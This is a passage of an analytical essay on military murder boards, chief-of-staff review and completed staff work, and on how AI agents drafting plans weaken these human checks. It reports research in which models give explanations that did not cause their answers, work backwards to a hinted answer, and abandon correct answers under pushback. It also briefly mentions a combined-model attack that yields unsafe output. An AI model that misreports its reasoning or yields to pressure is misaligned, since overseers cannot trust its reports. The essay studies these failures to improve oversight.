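Most accounts trace the term to the Pentagon. NASA credits the practice to Hans Mark, who directed its Ames Research Center from 1969 to 1977. The blog post *up before the murder board* (Transblawg, 2005) relays an older possible source from the language columnist William Safire. In 1916 a Massachusetts newspaper used "Murder Board" to translate *Mordkommission*, the German term for a police murder squad. The blogger doubts that the American expression came from there, and the translation would not explain how a term for a team of detectives came to mean a rehearsal.

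The term's meaning also varies. Encarta's definition, which the blog quotes, covers both a rapid-fire rehearsal for a press conference and a military board for selection or promotion. Green's Dictionary of Slang, under *murder*, also gives two senses: a selection panel, and a panel that grills candidates to prepare them for an interview or debate. Civilians have used the term for years. A Way with Words' *murder board* cites a 2005 newspaper report on the board that prepared John Roberts for his confirmation hearings as chief justice.

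Transblawg also repeats a newspaper's claim that the Pentagon requires a murder board of senior combat officers to vet important missions and reject any that are badly planned. The claim cites no regulation, so it is poor evidence of a formal requirement. A board with that power would be an approval authority, unlike the practice session discussed here, whose members can only advise the briefer.

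In military planning, the murder board seems to be a custom rather than doctrine. Neither the US Army's seven planning steps nor NATO's include one. The US Marine Corps' *Command and Staff Action* (2020) comes close in its advice on briefings, though it doesn't use the term there. It advises staff officers to practise the briefing, to know or be able to supply information about everything in it, including the acronyms, and to have background slides ready for questions about their references or options. Commanders also expect staff to give the data and reasoning behind a position. None of this requires the hostile questioning from colleagues that a murder board adds.

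Because the murder board is a custom, a headquarters can skip it in a busy week without breaking a rule. It can just as easily change the board's questions when an AI agent starts drafting.

### From the slide to the rejected option

Pentagon officials and officers commonly hold murder boards before they testify to Congress or brief the public. In fields such as satellite operations, where mistakes have serious consequences, the board includes specialists in the system under review and in every system connected to it. They examine the problem, the assumptions, the constraints and the proposed solution, and they are supposed to speak up if they have even a slight suspicion that something is wrong.

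For the port landing, a similar board might have a logistics officer, an engineer, an intelligence officer and someone to play the commander. At least one of them should come from outside the planning group. A major might show them a slide with 1,200 vehicles unloading at 300 a day, from day five to day eight.

The logistics officer starts with the slide and asks what the four days depend on. The major replies that both cranes must work. The engineer then asks where the figure of 300 comes from. The major says it comes from a port survey and, when questioned further, admits that the survey is three years old and that nobody has called the harbour since.

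The officer playing the commander now asks why the planners rejected the option of landing half the brigade at the second port. The major answers that the road inland crosses a bridge too weak for tanks. The officer asks whether engineers could strengthen it. The major says they could, but it would take six days, and the planners dropped the idea because unloading everything at the first port takes four.

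Each of these questions requires more knowledge than the one before. Anyone who can read the slide can repeat that unloading takes four days, and an officer with the planning files can find the survey. But the planners discarded the bridge scheme before it became a full course of action, so it may not appear in any document. To answer that question, the major must have been there or talked to someone who was.

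A murder board can easily waste its time on delivery. Time's *Briefings*, an essay that mocks the military's devotion to briefings, describes superiors who rebuke a briefer for running late, losing eye contact or using slang, and officers who trembled or vomited before briefing senior commanders. A board that concentrates on delivery may make the briefer more polished without checking whether the content is right.

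If the session goes well, the major rewrites the slide to show that the rate depends on both cranes, prepares a background slide with the date of the survey, and has someone call the harbour. If the harbour reports a broken crane, the planners must redo the schedule before the briefing. After the real briefing, the staff may hold a quick review, called a hot wash, where they can compare the commander's questions with the ones they practised.

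### What a poor answer reveals

The board treats a poor answer as a sign of poor work. If the major can't explain the unloading rate, the members suspect that nobody examined it, and they look harder at the rest of the schedule. Four officers can therefore judge a long plan in an hour by asking a few questions instead of checking every line.

A briefer's answers have always been an imperfect guide to the quality of the staff work. A captain may stumble over sound work out of nerves, or talk well about a bad plan out of confidence. Questioning works only because officers who have done the work properly usually have the answers, and those who have skipped part of it usually don't.

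A briefer's answers are weaker evidence of a plan's quality when the briefer did not write the plan. An officer who read an agent's schedule an hour earlier may be unable to say where the rate came from, even if the schedule is excellent. If the agent has also supplied a list of likely questions with answers, the officer will seldom stumble, whether the schedule is excellent or useless.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the board loses. Suppose 20 of every 100 plans contain a serious flaw, and the board asks one searching question about each plan.

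| Briefer | Poor answers from the 80 sound plans | Poor answers from the 20 flawed plans | Chance that a plan is flawed after a poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the plan | 8 | 14 | 64% |
| Read an agent's plan | 32 | 10 | 24% |
| Read an agent's plan and rehearsed with the agent | 4 | 2 | 33% |

When officers wrote their own plans, a plan has a 64 percent chance of being flawed if the officer answers poorly, compared with 20 percent before questioning, and the board catches 14 of the 20 flawed plans. When officers have only read their plans, most poor answers are false alarms, because the plans are sound. If these officers rehearse with the agent first, there are almost no false alarms, but the board misses 18 of the 20 flawed plans.

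The rehearsed briefers are the most dangerous for a commander. A board will soon notice that something is wrong with its method if it hears 32 officers flounder over sound plans, but it gets no such warning when almost all the answers it hears are good.

Murder boards have always created a milder version of this problem for human staffs. A board is a rehearsal, so the commander can infer less from the briefer's fluency. The board compensates because its members examine the work and can report what they find. When an AI agent rehearses the briefer before the board meets, the board's questions no longer come as a surprise, and the agent can't replace the board's scrutiny because it has no outside knowledge.

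### Rehearsal as a way to learn the plan

A good reply to this worry is that preparation may teach the briefer the plan, just as practice questions teach students in school. An officer who works through 100 questions about the landing will learn where the timing is tight and what depends on the cranes. If the officer can then use that knowledge in new situations, its coming from an agent hardly matters to the commander.

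How much the officer learns probably depends on how the agent is set up. An officer who is given questions and model answers side by side can memorise the answers or keep the sheet at hand. If the agent instead asks a question, waits for an answer and then points to the page that supports or contradicts it, the officer has to think and open the source. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether users of AI drafts remember and understand them.

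An officer who studies the plan thoroughly learns what the agent wrote and can work out what follows from it. But studying the plan won't reveal the scheme with the weak bridge if no one considered it, or the engineer's doubts about the survey if the agent never had them.

As in a back brief, the most useful questions are those nobody has prepared for. The board could ask for the agent's list of questions beforehand and avoid everything on it. It might also have the major redo the schedule on a whiteboard as if only one ship could enter the harbour at a time, or ask which part of the plan the major personally checked, and how. A major who does well on these understands the plan, though the board still has to check the unloading rate for itself.

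### Questioning the agent

If the major doesn't know why the brigade lands at the first port, a board member may want to ask the agent. The agent will answer at once, but it writes that answer in response to the question, and the answer may not describe what happened when it wrote the plan.

If the board opens a new session and pastes in the plan, the agent has no record of drafting it and will compose a plausible reason from the text alone. An agent that keeps a memory between sessions is better placed to answer, but *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent is not the same system from one week to the next. The board may be questioning an agent that has read fifty more documents since it wrote the plan.

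The board also cannot check the answer by looking inside the model. According to Richard and colleagues, developers cannot interpret the internal mechanisms of their most advanced models, so testers mainly give a model selected inputs and observe its behaviour. Researchers have begun to trace those mechanisms, and their results suggest caution about what a model reports.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

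In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. When the model added 36 and 59, one path inside it estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is a correct way to add, but it was not what the model had done.

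Their second example is closer to headquarters work. The researchers gave the model a calculation too hard for it and mentioned an answer that the user had supposedly worked out by hand. The model wrote out steps that led to that answer, but the tracing showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate figure that would produce the expected result. A colonel who tells an agent that the landing should take about four days might receive a calculation worked backwards from that figure. These are case studies of an older model, and the researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

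In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested the reasoning that models write down before they answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models mentioned the hints less often on the harder set of questions. Accounts that left the hint out also tended to be longer than those that included it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is honest.

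Hints are artificial, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found a similar fault without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one thing is larger than another and whether it is smaller. Some models answered yes to both and gave a sensible-looking argument each time. Both answers can't be right, so the arguments probably didn't determine them. The rate of such contradictions was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini, but 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. Stronger models did much better on this test, although the same DeepSeek and Claude models did badly with the hints.

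The difference may lie in how much a model needs its written reasoning. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that a model could hardly use without working something out first (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025). The models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used these hints. A long unloading calculation is likely to resemble METR's harder hints, so the working an agent wrote at the time is worth reading. A preference for one port because it came first in the file, or because the colonel seemed to favour it, needs no working and may leave no trace in the written reasoning.

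Developers have replaced all of these models, and none of the studies used military plans, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current agent would misreport its reasons to a murder board. The studies do show that a model can give a fluent, sensible reason that played no part in its answer, and that the reader can't tell this from the text.

People can also misreport the reasons for their choices. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality. A major's account of why the planners rejected the second port may be just as unreliable. But the board can ask other members of the planning group what they remember, and the major's knowledge of the bridge is still useful even if the bridge was not the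 real reason for the choice.

### Pressing for an answer

Members of a murder board also judge the work by how the briefer responds to challenge. If a colonel calls an unloading rate absurd, the members gain some confidence in the figure when the major briefing it calmly defends it with survey data, and lose confidence when the major backs down immediately. Language models often back down when challenged, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the work.

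Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues tested this in *SycEval* (2025) with versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that developers have since replaced. The models answered questions in mathematics and medicine, and the researchers then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong. The models changed their answers to agree 58 percent of the time. They went from wrong to right in 43.5 percent of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7 percent.

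The last figure, 14.7 percent, is a share of all cases, including those that began with a wrong answer. At least 43.5 percent began that way, so at most 56.5 percent began with a right answer, and the models abandoned at least a quarter of those (14.7 out of 56.5). Objections that came with a citation led the models to abandon right answers most often. In a headquarters, a colonel who misremembers a manual but cites its number could be especially likely to persuade an agent to drop a correct figure.

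Models can also hold too firmly to a first answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models answer a question, gave them advice from a second model and asked them to answer again. Models that could see their first answer grew more confident in it and changed it less often than models that could not. Yet they also gave opposing advice too much weight relative to supporting advice. How firmly an agent holds to an earlier answer may therefore depend on whether it can still see that answer.

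"Are you sure?" is therefore a poor question for an agent. Whether the agent keeps its figure or changes it, the board still doesn't know if the original was right. The members could instead open two fresh sessions with the same files, and object in one that 300 vehicles a day is too high and in the other that it is too low. If the agent agrees with both objections, the board can disregard both replies and go back to the survey.

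### Answers that somebody can check

An agent can still be a useful witness if the board asks questions whose answers it can check against something else.

| Question for the agent | What the board can check |
|---|---|
| Where does the figure of 300 vehicles a day come from? | The page of the survey |
| Do any two ships need the same berth at once? | The schedule |
| Which other landing schemes did you draft? | The saved record of the agent's work |
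| Does day eight depend on both cranes? | A new schedule drafted with one crane |
| Why did you prefer this port? | How good the reason is, but not whether it decided the choice |

The agent's honesty about where it got the survey figure hardly matters. It may have taken 300 from somewhere else and found the page only when the board asked, but the schedule can use the figure if the page supports it and the survey is reliable. The board still has to open the page, and, as with the mission analysis briefs, a correct citation won't show what the agent left out.

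As in the handover to the operations staff, the saved record of the agent's work is a better guide than its later explanations. Richard and colleagues argue that testers should judge an agent by both its final output and its whole path through a task, including the tools it used, what it stored and the work it passed to other agents. A board could use the same record to see that the agent opened the port survey but not the report on the bridge. The agent therefore can't have preferred the first port because of that report's findings on the bridge, even if it now says it did, though the record doesn't reveal the actual reason.

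The board should ask the major why the first port is preferable. The agent can suggest reasons, and the major can test them, reject the weak ones and defend the rest before the board. The members then judge whether those reasons justify using the port for the landing. They don't need to know whether the same reasons led the agent to choose it.

When a murder board asks a major why the plan uses one port instead of another, the honest answer will sometimes be that the agent chose it and nobody has looked at the other port. Murder boards customarily treat this as a terrible answer, and a major who expects to be humiliated for it will have the agent write a more convincing one. A board that wants to find such gaps has to treat the admission as useful and give the major time to look at the other port before the briefing.

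## Chief-of-staff review and completed staff work

Murder boards are optional, but few important papers reach a commander without going through the chief of staff. The chief can't read them all closely, and decides which to trust partly by who wrote them, which sections agreed to them and how carefully prepared they look. An AI agent can make a paper look carefully prepared with no effort from the staff, so its appearance is weaker evidence of quality. If the other sections also use agents to respond, their agreement is weaker evidence too, and the chief has to learn more from the officer who brings the paper.

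### What the chief of staff does

The Army's *Staff Officers Field Manual: The Staff and Combat Orders* (1940) already placed every staff's sections under a "coordinating head" who was directly responsible to the commander. In a division or larger unit, this was the chief of staff. In a brigade or smaller unit, it was the executive, now called the executive officer.

The 1997 edition of the U.S. Army's FM 101-5, *Staff Organization and Operations*, lists twenty duties for the chief of staff. The chief supervises every task the staff receives, enforces the planning timeline, and makes sure the sections coordinate with one another and with other headquarters. The chief also checks that staff work fits the mission and the commander's guidance. Officers may take a recommendation straight to the commander, but they must tell the chief.

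Under the same manual, the chief should understand the commander's intent at least as well as the subordinate commanders do, and should know the commander's personality and instincts. The chief is therefore well placed to check an agent's draft. A chief who heard the commander make the landing conditional on the quay would notice if the draft order set the landing for day five instead. The manual also allows the commander to authorise staff officers to issue orders without the commander's personal approval. The check matters most in those cases, because the chief may be the last senior person to read the text.

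Chiefs of joint headquarters do similar work on a larger scale. *Joint Headquarters Organization, Staff Integration, and Battle Rhythm* (2019), a paper from the Joint Staff's training directorate (J7), favours the traditional structure partly because section directors answer to the commander through the chief. The chief also produces the terms of reference, which set out who is responsible for what, and approves the outlines under which working groups meet. A joint headquarters may list more than a hundred such groups and use 30 or 40 at a time. The directors should vet each course of action fully before the commander sees it.

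### One paper from desk to signature

Suppose the chief asks the division's logistics section how to keep the port's cranes working around the clock. The section head picks a captain as action officer, the person who carries a piece of staff work through to a decision.

She follows the steps in the 1997 U.S. Army manual. She writes a short problem statement and has the chief approve the wording. She lists the facts and states an assumption wherever a crucial fact is missing. Then she thinks up possible solutions, looks for more evidence in documents and from people who know the port, and drops any solution that is infeasible, costs too much or wouldn't solve the problem. Along the way she notes where other sections may object, so she can deal with their objections early.

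The division has two remaining options, to hire local crews or to fly in Army crane operators. The captain recommends the local crews and sends a draft to the other sections, which examine it from their own point of view and the commander's. The lawyers concur, meaning they agree. The engineers concur and correct the number of operators for each crane. The intelligence section nonconcurs because an officer there has heard that dock workers are leaving the city.

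The captain can change the paper, persuade the intelligence officer, or refer the disagreement to the chief of staff. She telephones the harbour, learns that a third of the crews have gone, and adds a dozen Army operators as a reserve. The intelligence section now concurs. The chief reads a short paper with a list of the sections that agreed, sees that the commander can answer it with a clear yes or no, and passes it on.

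An agent could draft this paper, work out which sections should see it and merge their replies. The final text might be just as good, as long as somebody still phoned the harbour. But the captain would know less about the paper, because she learned why the reserve matters by dealing with the objection.

### The memo of 1942

The captain's paper follows the rule of completed staff work. *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work* (Lerch, 1942), the well-known original text, defines this as studying a problem and presenting a solution in such a form that the superior need only approve or disapprove it. Colonel Archer Lerch drafted the memo for the US Army's Provost Marshal General, and the *Army and Navy Journal* published it in January 1942.

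The memo tells the officer to work out all the details, however hard, without asking the superior, though the officer should consult other staff officers. The result is a single proposed action, in most cases one document ready for signature without comment. A superior who wants an explanation will ask for one. A rough draft is acceptable if it is complete, but the officer must not use it to hand the problem back to the superior. Lerch argued that the rule protects superiors from half-baked ideas and long memoranda, and helps an officer with a real idea to sell it.

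He closed by telling officers to ask themselves whether, in the superior's place, they would sign the paper and stake their "professional reputation on its being right". If not, the paper isn't finished. Under the 1997 U.S. Army manual, officers similarly prepare each product as if they were going to sign or brief it themselves.

An agent can meet the definition of completed staff work within minutes, because the definition describes a paper's form. But it can't meet the test of staking its professional reputation on the paper, because it has none to lose. An officer can do so for a paper that an agent drafted, much as commanders stake their reputations on orders that their staffs wrote. To do this, the officer must check enough of the paper to be confident in it, but the superior can't tell from the document whether the officer verified every figure or only skimmed the draft.

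Completed staff work makes the difference harder to spot because it keeps the reasoning out of the paper. That saved the superior's time and did little harm as long as the officer could explain the reasoning on request. When an agent wrote the draft, the headquarters may have only the recommendation. Later guidance calls for a fuller paper, with the alternatives and their advantages and disadvantages in the 1997 manual, and the data and reasoning behind a position in Marine Corps instruction on staff work. A chief whose staff drafts with agents has good reason to insist on this fuller version. But an agent can also write the rejected alternatives, so the most useful addition may be a few lines from the officer on what he or she personally checked.

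### Signs of care

A chief of staff who has no time to verify a paper looks for signs that someone else has checked it. The table compares what these signs suggest about a human drafter and about an AI agent.

| What the chief notices | If an officer drafted the paper | If an agent drafted it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format, spelling and abbreviations | The officer took trouble | Almost nothing |
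| Figures that match across annexes | Someone compared them | The figures match, but may share one wrong source |
| A full list of alternatives | The officer probably considered them | The agent listed them |
| The commander's favourite phrases | The officer knows the commander | The agent has read the commander's papers |
| The name of a harbour official and the date of a call | The officer asked somebody | The same, once the chief confirms the call |
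| The officer's record | Past analysis was sound | Past analysis was sound, but checking is a different skill |

Tidy formatting and matching figures are still good things in a paper, but the chief can no longer use them to judge the work that doesn't show on the page. A captain who got every abbreviation right had probably also telephoned the harbour, and three spelling mistakes in a paper suggested that the arithmetic might be careless too. Agents remove the spelling mistakes, so the chief no longer gets that warning.

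A familiar style is also easy to produce. Canter (2026) suggests in *Automating the Action Officer* that AI could tailor a senior official's talking points by analysing the speech patterns in earlier correspondence. This would suit the official, but a chief of staff who takes the right tone as evidence that the officer understands the commander would be wrong more often.

The officer's record stays useful for longer than the other signs, though it also needs updating. A captain with two years of sound papers has shown that she can analyse a problem, but she may never have had to find an error in someone else's fluent draft. AI may also make officers' records harder to tell apart. Canter cites research in which the efficiency gains from AI went mostly to less skilled, less experienced employees. If that holds for staff officers, the weakest captain's papers will look more like the best captain's,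 and the chief will need to question both about the content.

### When the concurring sections use agents

Concurrences are better evidence than neat writing because other people had to read the paper, or at least put their names to it. Suppose five staff sections each have a 30 percent chance of catching a particular error, such as a made-up figure. If they read the paper independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If all five give the paper to the same agent with the same files and accept its answer, they amount to little more than one reader. The chance could then fall to nearly 30 percent, although the chief would still see five concurrences.

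This comparison understates how well an agent would catch some kinds of error. An agent might catch 90 percent of contradictions between two annexes, and at that rate it would outperform five busy sections. It would be much less likely to catch the problem with the dock workers, because the intelligence officer based his objection on something he had heard. Giving each section's agent that section's own reports would help if someone had written the rumour down.

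Human staff sections don't review independently either. A busy section may sign because the operations section has already signed. Joint Staff J7 observes that the same expert often can't attend every working group. Colleagues then rely on the written estimate from that expert's section.

The chief could watch how often sections nonconcur. A sudden drop after they start using agents might mean that drafts have improved or that nobody is reading them. Richard and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in approvals of an agent's recommendations, which rise both when the system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine. They recommend measuring how often people reject a recommendation and recording why. The chief would learn more from sections' reasons for nonconcurring than from the count. A comment such as "The crews are leaving" shows that a person with outside knowledge read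 the paper, while a suggestion to shorten the second paragraph could come from anyone, including an agent.

### How well human authors understood their papers

All this assumes that the officer who wrote a paper understood it, which was often only partly true. The 1997 U.S. Army manual makes one officer responsible for preparing an order, but other sections write the parts in their fields. Staff officers write their estimates in a standard format and may base the estimate for the next operation on the current one. They must also be ready to represent other people's decisions as if they were their own. The manual warns that a commander who changes direction will, more often than not, not tell the staff officer why. A conscientious captain could therefore write a good order without knowing the reasons for what was in it.

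Staffs have also always copied, and officers could take responsibility for words they hadn't composed long before they had AI agents. *Executive Officer (XO)*, a page from an Army training circular, repeats several duties from the 1997 list almost word for word. Even the memo on completed staff work has two claimed origins. A naval blog's *Completed Staff Work* calls the original source unclear, because some reports name the US Army's Provost Marshal General and others a Canadian brigadier. The brigadier signed his version, *Completed staff work* (Smith, 1943), at the headquarters of First Canadian Army in August 1943. Its closing test is nearly identical to the American one. Smith has "presentations" where Lerch has "presentments". Smith may still have agreed with every line and been willing to stake his reputation on it.

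Still, even a copied paragraph was usually first written by someone in another headquarters who had a reason for it. When an agent writes the paragraph, there may be no such person unless an officer has checked it and worked out the reasons.

An agent may avoid some of the dangers of copying earlier work. A tired captain who reuses last year's landing order can leave the old port's unloading rate in the new order, whereas an agent with the current survey will probably use the current figure. A headquarters loses little understanding when an agent writes a monthly report on vehicle repairs, because templates removed most of the thinking from that job decades ago. It loses the most when the problem is new, because a human author with nothing to copy would have had to think.

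### The argument over automating action officers

Canter, a civilian strategic planner at the Pentagon, draws a similar line. He has been an action officer there, in the White House and in the intelligence community, and says the job is essentially the same as in 1956. He divides it into five stages: receiving a requirement, assigning it, analysing the problem, producing the deliverable, and following the decision through. He would automate the assignment stage most readily. He argues that an AI tool with access to organisation charts and regulations will consistently route tasks faster and more accurately than a human, though he gives no measurements. Agents could also start predictable tasks on time and consolidate progress reports.

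He considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate. He says officers should frame the problem themselves before they turn to AI, or the staff won't be able to explain how it reached its conclusions. He also expects models that flatter their users to worsen the existing problem of yes-men, and sees more use for AI as a devil's advocate.

Canter's main example is a failed attempt to merge operational and intelligence reporting into a new tool. An outgoing deputy ordered the work days before leaving office, several offices received the task by mistake, and the tool depended on technical systems that didn't exist. Canter thinks automation would have improved the assignment and the analysis but not the outcome, and that too much automation could have made a bad idea look legitimate. One case can't settle how much to automate, but this one illustrates that projects often fail for reasons other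 than slow routing.

The strongest argument for automation is that it saves time. According to the 1997 U.S. Army manual, a five-minute answer for the commander may take ten hours of staff work. The manual defends those hours, partly because research gives officers experience they can draw on in a crisis or in later command. Both views can be right, because some hours of staff work teach an officer more than others. The captain learned something by telephoning the harbour, but would have learned very little from an afternoon spent finding out which office handles port contracts.

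The two sides disagree more sharply about coordination. Canter wants several agents working in parallel, with one flagging tasks that nobody can carry out, another scoping the analysis and a third alerting interested offices early. When delay would do more harm than incomplete coordination, a system might leave some offices out. He admits this is politically dangerous and could make everyone think alike. He would let only older software that follows explicit rules written by people decide which offices to leave out.

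Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which separate agents plan supply, strikes and intelligence collection, and another agent merges the plans. Each plan is valid alone, but the plans assume different positions and timetables. The merging agent has replaced the exchanges in which staff sections used to check for such conflicts. Trainers at Joint Staff J7 have seen a comparable problem in human staffs. They report, without giving figures, that staffs that struggle to give the commander good material often have a breakdown between their directors, working groups and planning teams. Leaving an office out saves time by removing a check, so the chief of staff should make that choice for each paper instead of leaving it to a routing tool by default.

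Accountability is the least disputed point. Canter calls it a nightmare for an agency to excuse its mistakes with a version of "the computer did it." A chief can discourage this by treating an error in an agent's draft like an error in the officer's own writing, which preserves the reputation test of 1942. The policy is fair only if officers have time to check what they submit.

### Exercising a staff and testing an agent

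Training a human staff also gives its chief confidence in it. Under the 1997 U.S. Army manual, the commander is responsible for training the staff and the chief organises the training. Large headquarters then run simulated operations while outside observers watch. No exercise proves that a staff will plan well in war, but the commander sees how its members work under pressure and expects them to behave much the same way later.

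For AI, Richard and colleagues divide this kind of confidence into a claim about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the tests apply to real use. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that a system's behaviour is repeatable and that test results stay valid until somebody changes the system. All eight hold less well for agents, so a headquarters can have good test results but no sound reason to expect the same performance in an operation.

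A human staff would fail several of these assumptions as well.

| | Human staff | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test | Costly, and officers remember the last one | Cheap, from the same starting point each time |
| Same task, same result? | No, two staffs write two plans | No, two runs can give two plans |
| Changes after the test | People come and go, and everyone can see it | Memory can alter behaviour with no declared change |
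| Do good parts make a good whole? | Not without training together | Not reliably |
| Spread of a failure | Mostly one headquarters | Every headquarters that uses the same model |

A large advantage of using an agent is that it can easily be tested many times. If an agent gets a landing order seriously wrong in 5 percent of runs, there is about a 60 percent chance that ten test runs will show no serious error (0.95¹⁰). Testers need 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. No headquarters could hold the same ten-day exercise 59 times. But the result applies only to similar orders and to the agent as it was during the test.

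Changes after testing are more of a problem with agents than with human officers. When a new operations officer arrives, the chief knows it and watches the first few papers closely. An agent with a memory can change without notice. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the tested system and occasionally giving both versions the same live inputs, to see how far the working version has drifted. They also favour narrow claims and approvals that expire. A headquarters might clear an agent to draft landing orders from a named set of documents, for six months or until its model or tools change. Most staffs are less strict with a captain, who can move from port landings to river crossings without a new test.

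When an agent joins a team, the whole team should be tested together. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time, though each model complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack, not a planning staff, but headquarters already know that adding new members to a team can be difficult. Joint Staff J7 report that joint staffs often struggle to integrate reservists and other individual reinforcements, and recommend training them in the headquarters' own procedures.

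The testing paper relies on public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and mainly infers agents' weaknesses from how they work, without testing any agents. It also leaves the assessment of human supervision, which a chief of staff most needs, to later research. A headquarters could begin that assessment by using its agent in the next staff exercise. The paper describes planting known faults in a system to see whether it detects them. Observers could similarly plant an error in the unloading rate in one of the agent's drafts, then see whether the action officer, the concurring sections or the chief notices it before the draft reaches the commander.

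## Whether people can explain and defend drafts that an AI wrote

In a comparison at the US Army Command and General Staff College, which prepares mid-career officers for staff work, two students using AI agents spent two hours on a mission analysis that took fourteen students without them about five. The published account rates the documents but reports no test of how well the two students understood them. Civilian experiments suggest that people usually remember and understand less of a draft when a language model wrote it. The size of the difference depends on how they worked and whether they expected questions.

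### Fourteen students against two

Thad Weist, an instructor at the college, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student there, describe the trial in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The fourteen students worked in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. They read the order and its annexes, pooled what they knew, and wrote running estimates, an analysis of the enemy and the ground, a problem statement and a mission statement.

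The other two students spent their first hour building agents on a Palantir data platform. One agent read all the scenario documents and listed facts, assumptions, tasks, constraints and risks. A second read only the base order, the intelligence annex and intelligence doctrine, and described the enemy and the terrain. A third merged their work into a timeline, problem and mission statements, and criteria for comparing courses of action. A fourth made the slides using only the other agents' output, because it had no access to the original documents. A language model wrote the agents' instructions, which was meant to avoid bias.

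The agents' briefing scored 60 percent for equivalence to the human one, and 90 percent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. The intelligence section scored only 30 percent because the agent could describe an obstacle map but not draw one. Weist and Kepley found the agents' problem and mission statements clearer than the students' versions. Some elements, such as risk assessments, were missing because the instructions had gaps.

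The account omits the scorer's name and whether the scorer knew which team had made each briefing. A score of 100 percent meant an exact match with the human product, so a paragraph could not score higher by improving on it. Like the Air Force experiments at Nellis, the trial measured the product and the time it took.

The two students' total also lists no rehearsal, which is when briefers tend to discover questions they can't answer. The fourteen students' five-hour total includes half an hour of rehearsal, although its listed parts add up to five and a half hours.

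If everyone worked throughout, the human staff put in about 70 hours of officers' time and the pair put in 4. In a staff of fourteen, whoever wrote the logistics estimate can answer a question about fuel. The pair would have to answer questions on every field after an hour or so with the products. They might have done well, since they had designed the agents and probably knew which documents each slide drew on. The college could test this with little effort by asking both teams the same twenty questions without their slides, then changing one fact in the scenario and asking what follows.

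Weist and Kepley accept that a coherent AI draft can hide unresolved priorities that a human staff would have argued over. They reply that human validation and training in how to task an AI reduce the danger, but the trial measured neither.

A related trial at the college gives their reply some support. In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, they and Major Braxton Musgrove describe a wargame in which an agent decided the result of each move. In one turn, three friendly companies had to hold more than five enemy companies in place. The agent ruled that the friendly force would keep 75 percent of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40 percent. The staff thought this too optimistic and asked why. The agent cited the aircraft and artillery supporting the attack. The planners had assumed, without realising it, that these would have little effect.

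The staff then ran the turn again. Friendly combat power fell to 65 percent with weak artillery, 70 percent with weak air support and 55 percent with both. The rerun shows only that the result depended on those inputs. Weist and his colleagues say it proved the agent's logic sound, but real artillery might be less effective than the doctrinal tables suggest. The planners could now tell a commander what the 75 percent figure depended on and how far it would fall with weak support. They questioned the figure because it clashed with their experience. If it had looked about right, they would probably have accepted it.

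### Help where officers know least

The Marine Corps' staff college gave a language model to a small number of students in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–2025. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) relies on surveys and the vendor's usage counts, so it can report when students used the model but not what they understood afterwards. The students used it most during mission analysis and outside their own specialties. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener on it when an exercise made him a supply or information planner.

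His preference is sensible, because he can learn more from the model about supply than about artillery. But he is less likely to notice a wrong supply figure, or to be able to defend a correct one. In the largest exercise, where many students worked in their own specialties, those who consulted the model often found its answers redundant. The officers in a headquarters who use AI most for drafting may therefore be the ones least able to explain or defend the drafts.

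The students also tended to ask one another instead of the model. Chapa and Cantu see this as a barrier to adoption and recommend fixed points at which a team must bring in AI output. But the habit helps people understand the plan, because when a planner asks the logistics officer about fuel, both then know what the plan assumes.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a more worrying example from the US Army War College. In a July 2025 game about the Pacific, one team used Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o. Donovan produced a plan that looked valid but did not account for limits on resources. Thirty minutes into play, the team realised the plan was flawed, yet one member still defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change the plan.

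Because of earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset, and the players turned to it as soon as they could. The short delay evidently didn't keep them from fixing on its plan. In another exercise that month, students responding to a Chinese cyberattack did not consider Taiwan, and Donovan's output never mentioned it, because neither the scenario nor their papers did. Rehearsing with the same model would have done little to prepare them for a question about it. Wilcox and Metcalf call both cases anecdotal, and one player's remark isn't enough to tell how often officers defer to a machine.

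### Essays their writers could not quote

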